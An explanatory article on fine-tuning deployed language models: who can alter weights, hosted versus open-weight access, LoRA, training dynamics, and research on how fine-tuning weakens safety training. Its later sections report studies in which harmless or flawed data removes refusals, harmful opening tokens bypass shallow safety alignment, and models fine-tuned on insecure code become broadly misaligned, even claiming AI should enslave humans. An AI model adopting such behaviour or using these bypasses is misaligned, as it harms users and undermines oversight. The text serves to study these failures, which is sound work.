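# Fine-Tuning Deployed AI Models: Who Can Change the Weights and What Safeguards Apply

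## Weights, context and the people who can change them

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after its main training. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and businesses use it to fit a general assistant to a narrow job. The same technique can remove a model's refusals, so it matters who has access to it. Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the model. Giving the model different text to work from can also change its behaviour, but leaves those numbers alone.

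Suppose a shop runs a support chatbot on its website. The chatbot's answers are accurate, but they are five paragraphs long and the shop wants two sentences. The shop can instruct the model to be brief, or retrain it until brief answers are the default.

### Two ways to get shorter answers

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that together determine how it turns input text into output text. A large model has billions of them, and training sets their values. McGraw Hill's *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* (2026) compares them to adjustable dials, as opposed to a list of memorised answers. No single dial controls the length of a model's answers, which depends on a great many weights at once. An engineer who wants a briefer model therefore supplies examples of brief answers, and the training software works out the adjustments.

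The context is everything the model takes as input before it answers. For the chatbot, that means the conversation so far, any help pages that the shop's software looks up and pastes in, and the system prompt, a standing instruction from the operator that customers normally never see. The shop can change the system prompt without changing the weights. To get shorter answers, it can add a line telling the model to reply in at most two sentences. The next reply should be shorter, though models sometimes don't follow instructions. If customers complain that the bot has become curt, the shop can delete the line.

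To retrain the model instead, the shop collects a few hundred real questions, writes the short answer it wants for each, and trains the model further on the pairs. The model then answers briefly without being instructed to. Google Cloud, which offers customers both methods for its Gemini models, advises them to start with prompting and to fine-tune only if they need better performance or the same errors keep recurring. It suggests starting with about a hundred examples. Fine-tuning can also save computing time, because a long instruction has to be processed with every reply and a tuned model can do without it. The saving is tiny for one line about length, but it could matter to a shop with ten pages of house style in its prompt.

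Developers save the weights at various points during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's report on how it tested the models, uses the word "snapshots" instead. Dates in model names often distinguish checkpoints. For example, OpenAI lists one of its models as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and a customer who requests it by that name expects to get the same weights every time.

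An early checkpoint only continues whatever text it receives. Later rounds of training make it an assistant, and these include safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. Anthropic has "helpful-only" versions of its models without these safeguards, and it has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. The results of safety training are stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, so there is no separate safety file that a developer could lock. When the shop retrains its chatbot for brevity, it adjusts or adds to weights that the bot's refusals also depend on.

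### One checkpoint, millions of conversations

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers. The provider's computers run every customer's question through the same weights to produce a reply, and only the context differs between requests. A provider with many users keeps identical copies of one checkpoint on many machines and sends each request to whichever machine is free.

Separate weights for every user would be prohibitively expensive at current model sizes. Metavert's *Open-Weight Models*, a commentator's survey of the field, gives 1.6 trillion parameters (in practice, weights) for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and 2.4 trillion for a Qwen model that Alibaba released in August 2026. Even at one byte per weight, a personal copy of V4-Pro would fill 1.6 terabytes. Separate weights would also be impractical to test, because a developer can spend weeks examining one checkpoint before release and could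 not do that for a million of them.

This arrangement is why talking to a model does not teach it anything lasting. If a customer tells the chatbot that its answers are too long, it will give shorter ones for the rest of that conversation because the complaint is now part of the context, but the next customer will get long answers again. Some products have a feature called memory that carries notes from one conversation to another, but these notes are usually text that the software inserts into the context of the next conversation.

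Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. Nothing users have typed to it since its release is in its weights. A provider may save conversations and train on them later, but somebody has to decide to do that separately and carry it out, and the training produces a new checkpoint.

### Who can reach the weights

If the shop built its chatbot in the usual way, by sending requests to a large provider, the bot runs on a shared model, meaning one checkpoint that serves many users. The shop's line in the system prompt affects only its own bot. If the developer retrained the shared model to be brief, every user would get shorter answers, including the novelist who wanted a chapter. Only the developer's authorised staff can make that change.

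The shop can get its own retrained model through hosted fine-tuning. It uploads its file of questions and short answers, and the provider runs the training. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the customer then receives the new model's name. The shop uses that name in its requests in place of the old one. Only the shop can call the new model, and the shared model does not change. The shop chooses the examples but never holds the weights. AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, part of the Amazon Bedrock documentation, states that Amazon stores and manages the custom model and does not use the customer's examples to train its own base models.

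A private variant can combine the original model with a small set of added parameters, usually called an adapter, instead of being a full second copy. Google Cloud describes its supervised tuning this way. The company also offers full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and warns that it costs more to train and to run.

Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service depend on the provider to keep a variant running as well as to create it. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through the company's service. OpenAI is now closing that service. New customers lost access on 7 May 2026, organisations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost the ability to start new training on 2 July, and the remaining self-serve customers will lose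 it on 6 January 2027. Existing variants keep working only until OpenAI retires their base model. Variants of GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027 unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity.

The shop can also download a model, run it on its own hardware and retrain it as it likes, subject to the licence, without going through a provider. The hardware needed varies enormously. Singh, in *Knowledge Nugget*, cites Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run on a Mac or PC with a single consumer graphics processor. Metavert points out that few organisations can run a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and that most people who use such a model do so through someone else's service. More or less anyone with a computer can therefore change a small downloaded model, but changing the largest ones requires owning or renting a great deal of computing power.

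The same model can sometimes be fine-tuned by more than one of these routes. A Microsoft list of models that customers may fine-tune included closed ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and downloadable ones such as Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A shop that tunes gpt-oss-20b on Microsoft's machines gets a private variant. If it downloads the model and tunes it on its own computers, it has its own changed copy, which it can give to anyone the licence permits.

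### What "open" covers

A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and closed-weight if the developer keeps the weights private and sells access to the model. One company can have both kinds. OpenAI, for example, publishes the weights of gpt-oss but not those of the models behind ChatGPT. Both kinds are common. Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* cites a French catalogue of 648 language models, dated 2 November 2026, that lists 310 as open-weight and 241 as closed-weight.

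Open-weight and open-source releases differ, though open-weight is often taken to mean open-source. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) divides a model into its weights, its code and its training data. An open-weight release supplies the weights. An open-source release, by the Initiative's definition, also supplies the training code and either the data or a detailed account of how the developer assembled it. The definition is meant to secure the freedoms to use, study, modify and share the model without asking permission. As Clubic explains, the developer must describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not publish the dataset. PBS therefore slightly overstates the requirement when it describes the training data as a key element of the definition. Some free-software advocates object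 to letting developers withhold the data.

Few prominent models meet even the compromise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the required data recipe. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* counts Initiative-approved licences on half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report, but cautions that this does not make them open-source AI. The Initiative gives Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, as an example of open-source AI. Because Ai2 released the full training data and the intermediate checkpoints, researchers could inject new information into the training data and watch the model memorise or forget it.

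The Initiative argues that releasing only the weights restricts modification as well as study. This is true for anyone who wants to repeat the original training with different data, but much less so for the shop, which needs only the weights and its own few hundred examples, or for someone who wants to train the refusals out. Publishing the weights is therefore the decisive step in letting others change a released model's behaviour. The missing data and code matter more to someone trying to find out what an earlier party trained into the model.

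### Filters around the weights

A commercial AI product includes more than its weights. For example, Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "sharing identical model weights", but the two products have different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted individuals and organisations and has looser safeguards in those fields. Much of the difference comes from classifiers, which are separate programs that examine an exchange and can stop it.

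A filter can also divert a request to another model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described how the earlier Fable 5 sent certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so the reply came from different weights. Filters also block some harmless requests by mistake, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's classifiers will do this.

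A model with looser filters can still refuse harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt also improved the model's handling of harmful requests on Anthropic's own chat site. Users of a hosted model therefore encounter trained refusals, written instructions and outside filters together, and usually cannot tell which one caused a particular refusal.

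Someone who downloads a model gets its trained refusals but has to supply any other safeguards. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports on a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA make this point to businesses. Open-weight models often come as bare files, and whoever holds them can alter or remove the safety behaviour, so safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". Microsoft and NVIDIA hold that the risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, and do not conclude that open weights are always riskier. A shop can put its own filters around a downloaded chatbot, but it has to decide to do so.

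### Four questions for every route

A limited number of the developer's staff can change the weights of the shared model. Any customer the provider admits can change those of a private variant, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can change those of a downloaded copy.

Who is affected by a change to the weights depends on which copy is changed. The shop's variant affects the shop's customers. A change to the shared model affects everyone who uses it, most of whom had no say in it. Changing a downloaded copy affects one user at first, but can affect any number of people if that user republishes it.

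Anthropic ran most of its pre-release tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself and brought in outsiders for others. With a private variant, the provider can inspect both the training examples and the resulting model, while the shop will mainly check whether the answers got shorter. Nobody has to check a downloaded copy before it runs, unless a law or contract requires it.

Fine-tuning can be undone if the original weights have been kept. A developer that has kept the previous checkpoint can put it back into service. An Amazon customer can delete a custom model and train another without affecting the base model. The shop can restore a downloaded model from the original files. However, as Singh notes, the original developer may be unable to withdraw weights that have already spread widely.

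## How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning on the shop's file of questions and short answers changes the model in many small steps, each using one example or a small batch. With 400 examples in batches of eight, two passes through the file take 100 steps.

### One training step

Suppose one example pairs the question "Can I return shoes I've worn outside?" with the answer "No. We only accept unworn shoes." The training software feeds in the question, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Say it gives 70% to "Thank", as in "Thank you for reaching out", 20% to "No", and 10% to all other tokens combined. The shop's answer begins with "No", so the prediction was poor.

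The software measures how poor the prediction was with a single number, called the loss. Language models usually use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The model gave "No" a probability of 20%, so the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If it had given "No" 90%, the loss would have been about 0.11. The software calculates a loss for each later token in the shop's answer in the same way, giving the model the correct preceding tokens each time, and adds up the losses.

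Next it computes the gradient, which contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The calculation starts with the raw scores the model gives tokens before converting them to probabilities. The gradient for each score is the token's probability, minus one if the token is correct. This is −0.8 for "No" and +0.7 for "Thank", so the loss falls if the score for "No" goes up and the score for "Thank" goes down. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the model's layers to compute the gradient for each weight.

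Finally the software changes the weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of weights being trained, L(θ) is the loss those weights produce on the current example or batch, and ∇L(θ) is the gradient of that loss. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and the arrow means the new values replace the old. If a weight is 0.5, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.00005, the new weight is 0.4999.

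Ren's thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that a step based on a few examples is noisy and may not reduce the loss on the whole dataset. Many such steps together usually do. The rule makes the tokens in the shop's answers more likely. It does not refer to brevity, which is only one of the things those answers have in common.

### Why answers to unrelated questions change

The example is about shoes, but the weights it changes also help to answer questions about gift cards and French grammar. For a single small step, there is a simple approximation of the side effect. If the software trains on example A, the loss on some other example B changes by about

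ΔL_B ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

The dot stands for multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. The sum is positive when training on A and training on B would change the weights in similar ways, so training on A also improves the model on B. When the changes are opposed, the sum is negative and the model gets worse on B. In a model with just two weights and gradients of (2, 1) for A and (1, −3) for B, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so training on A raises the loss on B. With billions of weights, the sum will often be too small to matter but is rarely exactly zero.

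*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too many harmless requests, uses a fuller version of this formula. It splits the effect of training on prompt A on the model's output for prompt B into three parts: the model's current probabilities for B, the error on A, and a measure of how similarly the outputs for the two prompts respond to changes in the weights. This similarity may not match a person's judgment of which questions are related. The formula describes only one training step, and the similarities change as training continues.

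This is why the shop's bot gives shorter answers on topics that aren't in the training file. Updates from examples about shoes and lamps change the model's vocabulary in different ways, but every update makes it more likely to end its answer early, so that effect accumulates. The shop wants shorter answers, but it may not want other effects that accumulate in the same way, such as a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests.

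In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied narrow fine-tuning that makes a model behave badly on some unrelated questions but not others. They compared the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt) before and after the training, and found that the shifts on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the shifts on test prompts. Activations recorded before the fine-tuning also helped to predict how badly the model would later behave on particular questions. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several earlier studies that also found coherent shifts rather than scattered errors. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such wide effects.

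### Three training signals

The shop uses supervised fine-tuning, in which it supplies prompts together with the answers it wants. A person or a stronger model has to write those answers. Every token in them contributes to the loss, so the model picks up a pattern from relatively few examples. It also picks up unintended patterns. For example, if an employee writes the answers and never apologises in them, the bot will probably stop apologising.

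Preference training uses a prompt, two answers and a judgement about which is better. It suits qualities that people find easier to recognise than to write down, such as tone. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the starting model did.

DPO can widen that gap while making both answers less likely. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 10% to 8% and the rejected one from 5% to 1%. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities.) The ratio rises from 2:1 to 8:1, but six percentage points have gone to answers nobody judged. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that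 handle images as well as text, traces the effect to pairs whose rejected answer was an "easy negative". The shop would do better to compare two plausible replies than a good reply and gibberish.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs prompts and a way to score answers, but no example answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the software scores them and compares each score with the average. If four answers get 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and training makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. The score can come from a program that checks a sum or runs some code, from people, or from a second model trained on people's preferences. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

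Supervised: L = −E[log π(y|x)], with y taken from the supplied answers

RL: L = −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with y written by the model itself

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, E is an average over examples, and A is the advantage, meaning y's score compared with those of the other answers to x. If all four answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. RL therefore works best on tasks the model already gets right some of the time. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the related result, in a simplified setting, that RL strengthens all the valid strategies the model already had, while supervised training strengthens only the ones in the demonstrations. RL also depends heavily on how answers are scored. If a shop rewarded only short answers, its bot would learn to give short answers even when they didn't help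 the customer.

### What the model forgets

Training a model on a new task can damage skills it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that specialising a model in mathematics, tool use or biomedicine often reduces its general abilities. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss comes from the choice of training signal.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with many different settings. At equal skill on the new task, the RL versions kept more of their old abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and tuned models on the new task. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The fit was very close in a toy image-recognition experiment (an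 R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect) and looser in the language models (0.71).

The toy experiment also made it possible to calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. This suggests that RL's advantage comes from training the model on its own answers, which keeps it close to its starting point, and that supervised training can have the same advantage if its examples are close enough to the model's own output.

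Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that badly chosen settings have given supervised training an unfair reputation for causing forgetting. In one comparison on tool use, lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced the model's score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more on a set of old skills such as coding and general knowledge. In another, a supervised run with different settings matched RL's score on the new task with essentially no forgetting. They also found that a training method designed to prevent forgetting could still cause a lot of it if they chose the settings purely for performance on the new task.

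Other 2026 work supports parts of both accounts. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the methods on a small Qwen model and found that supervised training taught the task faster but disrupted more of the model's internal circuits. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, demonstrations written by a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) showed mathematically, for a very simple classifier, that even correct examples can disturb earlier learning if the classifier also learns their style.

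Forgetting most likely depends on how much training changes the model. RL tends to change it less than supervised training does, but supervised training can also change it less with gentler settings or with examples written in something like the model's own style. The shop should therefore test the tuned bot on questions unrelated to brevity, because if it only checks that the answers got shorter, it may well choose the version that has forgotten the most.

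### LoRA

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the software has to store gradients and other working numbers alongside the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Researchers at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021).

Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular grids of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA uses

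W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and their product BA is the same size as W. The width of B, which is also the height of A, is the rank. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, and multiplying them fills a whole grid in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Rank 16 adds together sixteen such grids. LoRA can thus change every entry of W, but only in patterns that a few rows and columns can produce. In the original method B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. Implementations usually also multiply BA by a constant.

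A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, the adapter's matrices A and B each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. The adapter's size is the rank times the sum of the original matrix's two dimensions, so halving the rank halves the adapter. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8, which would need 65,536 numbers for this matrix.

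The savings can be even larger across a whole model, because an engineer can leave some matrices unchanged. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at rank 4. The file for each tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines, an AI company that promotes fine-tuning, tested whether LoRA's small addition to a model can learn as much as full fine-tuning. The experiments used Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets but fell behind on datasets that exceeded the adapter's capacity. It also did worse when the researchers adapted only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done, even when the number of trained weights was roughly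 the same.

Even a rank-1 adapter was enough for RL. Thinking Machines suggests this is because RL gives the model little information to store. The model can learn something from every token of a supervised example, but it gets only about one bit from an RL attempt that receives a single score at the end. The company's mathematics run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million weights.

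A small adapter can have a large effect on behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites studies in which a single rank-1 adapter produced the broad bad behaviour that Zhang and colleagues examined. An adapter's file size is therefore a poor guide to how much testing the tuned model needs.

### Separate and merged adapters

The provider can run the shop's adapter in two ways. One is to keep it separate from the base model and compute Wx + BAx for each of the shop's requests, where x is the input to the matrix W. Other customers' requests use Wx alone. To withdraw the adapter, the provider stops adding BAx.

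Alternatively, an engineer can merge the adapter by computing W + BA once and storing the result as ordinary weights. Merging avoids the extra calculation on every request and gives the new behaviour to everyone who uses the merged checkpoint. An engineer could use the same 35-megabyte file to create a private variant for one shop or to change the model that millions of people share.

Anyone who still has the adapter can reverse the merge. Hu and colleagues describe subtracting BA to recover the original weights, then adding a different adapter for another task. Someone who has only the merged model can't do this, because the file doesn't record which part of each weight came from fine-tuning.

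Separate adapters let a provider serve many customers from one base model, which saves storage. Hu and colleagues estimated that a hundred tuned versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes as one base model and a hundred adapters, against 35 terabytes as full copies. They warned that a server can't easily process requests for different customers together if it has merged their adapters into the weights. Keeping the adapters separate avoids this problem but is somewhat slower. Thinking Machines reports that modern serving software, including vLLM and SGLang, can hold many adapters in memory and answer requests for several of them in one batch.

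### Skills, styles and facts

Fine-tuning works well when the examples all display the same pattern, such as a house style or a fixed output format. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on a tool-use task that required both a format and a skill, because the model had to select the right software tool and fill in its arguments correctly. One of their supervised runs reached 64.26% on the task but badly damaged the knowledge of chemistry that the model had learned just before.

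Adding facts is less reliable, and there is less recent evidence about why. Some kinds of made-up answer become more common after fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this happens because training on many question-and-answer pairs can lead a model to answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. If the shop trained its bot on a 30-day return period for shoes and a 14-day period for headphones, the bot might learn to answer questions about returns with a number of days, but give the wrong number.

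An adapter probably has enough room to store the shop's returns policy. Thinking Machines cites an estimate, based on very long training on synthetic data, that networks can store about two bits per weight. At that rate, a rank-16 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with roughly 48 million weights, could hold about 12 megabytes, far more than the policy needs. But the update rule only makes particular sequences of tokens more likely. It doesn't create an entry the model can look up, so the model may not give the right fact when a customer phrases the question differently.

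Correcting an old fact may be harder than adding a new one. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* links forgetting to examples that conflict with something the model already predicts confidently. A changed returns policy could create such a conflict if the old one is widely published. The shop would also have to retrain the bot every time the policy changed. It is better off putting the current number of days for returns in the bot's context.

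People can also edit a model's weights directly, without training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes such edits in its survey of attacks. In their tests, editing attacks that had worked on earlier models had less effect on recent open ones. Direct editing requires access to the weights, so the shop could edit a model it had downloaded but not a variant on a provider's servers.

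## What fine-tuning does to safety behaviour

A chatbot fine-tuned on a shop's file about shoes, lamps and return periods can start answering harmful requests that it used to refuse, even though the file contains no such requests and nobody wants the chatbot to help with them. Flawed training data can also make a model give malicious answers to innocent questions.

### Harmless data, more harmful answers

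In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instruction data. They used Alpaca, which has about 50,000 instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model, and Dolly, which has 14,624 examples written by employees of the data company Databricks. They also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs 80,000 instructions with images. Before training, they removed the examples in Alpaca and Dolly that seemed related to safety, to imitate a trainer who takes no precautions.

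They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5. One pass through the training data raised it in every case:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
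| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after training. Training on deliberately harmful data damaged safety behaviour far more.

The training settings mattered a lot. Llama-2's 16.1% rate on Alpaca came from Meta's recommended settings. With a learning rate two and a half times as high and batches of 16 examples instead of 128, Llama-2's rate rose to 46.4%. More passes through the data did not raise the rate, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five. Freezing the original weights and training a LoRA adapter on Alpaca didn't protect the model. That gave a rate of 25.2% with batches of 16, compared with 23.6% for full fine-tuning with the same batch size and a lower learning rate.

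Fine-tuning weakened refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals, so a trainer who tests only for violent content could miss most of the damage. Qi and colleagues suggested that safety may weaken because the model forgets its safety training, or because training it to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse.

Later work suggests that the effect varies greatly between models and tasks. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), training on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 1.8% to 2.0% in Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama's, so this doesn't show that Gemma is more resistant. Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,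 had a small effect on both models.

Li and colleagues reported in 2026 that training on purely harmless examples could still make instruction-tuned models less safe, and that how well attacks and defences worked depended on the model. Other recent experiments mix harmful examples into the training data. In one, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on data that was 10% harmful, after which about 70% of its answers to harmful prompts were harmful. The shop's file should do much less damage than that. It is unclear from these studies how strongly harmless data affects the largest commercial models of 2026.

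### The first few words

In the 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues also argue that safety training is so easy to disturb because it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After those words, a refusal is the natural way to continue, and a model can learn that from ordinary text without any safety training.

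When base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which had not been through safety training, were forced to begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Conversely, when the safety-trained Llama-2's answers were started with five tokens of a harmful reply, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and 57.0% of the time with forty.

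The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token)

Training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor. The second factor can stay near one, and then anything that gets the model past its opening words also bypasses its safety training. To test whether real models had this weakness, the researchers compared the predictions of safety-trained and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between their predictions was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

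Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People who write example answers don't begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little feedback on how to recover from one.

This could also explain the damage from harmless data. Assistant models learn to open ordinary answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", and they give those phrases a very high probability. The shop's examples start with "No" or "Within 30 days" instead. The model gives these openings a low probability, so the loss and the gradient are large at the same positions that determine whether it refuses. In Llama-2, ten training steps on Samsum raised the rate of harmful answers to 22.1%, and the full run of more than 600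 steps raised it only to 25.5%. On a task that turns questions into database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. Qi and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, but the timing fits it well. The early rise also means the shop can't assume that 100 steps are too few to matter.

In another test, researchers trained Llama-2 further on 256 harmful requests, mixing in harmless instructions to preserve its other abilities. For half of the harmful requests, the model was trained to refuse after a harmful opening of up to 100 tokens, and for the rest it was trained to refuse from the start. When its answer began with five harmful tokens, the new model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original. After later training on Samsum, the new model's harmfulness rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original after the same training.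 The original had received no extra safety training, so the gain may come partly from additional practice at refusing.

Two later papers support parts of the account and complicate it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of preference training. Averaged over three models, this training suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the model's internal activations partway through harmful answers. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the activations distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the answer had gone. A model may therefore be able to detect that its answer is harmful and still continue it, which suggests that its safety behaviour is shallower than its ability to detect harm.

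### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

A model that loses its refusals complies with more harmful requests. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, described a different failure, which they had first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazi ideology, recommended illegal acts and asserted that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code.

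"Emergent Misalignment" reports that GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers to a selected set of open-ended questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. After the same tuning, the share was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit requests for harmful help, so a test made up of such requests could miss the misalignment.

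To narrow down the cause, Betley and colleagues trained control models on secure code, on examples of complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code with a user who asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None of these models showed similar misalignment. The researchers concluded that the misalignment depends on the intent the training examples seem to imply. An assistant that slips a flaw into someone's program looks malicious unless the user asked for the flaw for a purpose such as teaching.

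A related explanation is that fine-tuning changes the persona the model adopts as an assistant. Learning one kind of bad behaviour would then bring others with it, because in human writing they tend to belong to the same sort of character. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the persona can depend on the prompt. They re-examined the teaching examples, which had seemed safe, and found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test questions included cues from the training prompts. Giving an innocent reason for the insecure code had therefore confined the misalignment to certain contexts without removing it, which weakens the case that intent is the whole explanation.

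Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, so it doesn't require the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They warn against relying heavily on the base model's exact rates, because some answers counted as both insecure code and misalignment.

Other groups have found emergent misalignment after fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. They tested Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the effect also occurs in small models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, the newer of which has 397 billion parameters. Alignment scores fell in all four models.

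Most of these datasets are at least partly synthetic, so they are limited evidence about the effects of training on a real company's records. One group trained a model on incorrect human-written answers, and it became broadly misaligned, but the misalignment was accompanied by incoherent answers. The effect is also stronger when a question's format resembles the training data. For example, asking the insecure-code models to answer as a Python string increased the share of misaligned answers.

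The shop's tidy questions and accurate short answers are very different from sabotaged code. Old transcripts in which staff misled customers about refunds would be a more worrying source, and answers written by another model might be too. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a GPT-4.1 model, already misaligned by training on insecure code, generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A shop employee reading the resulting file would find nothing wrong with it, but training on it could still make another model misaligned.

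### Reducing the damage during training

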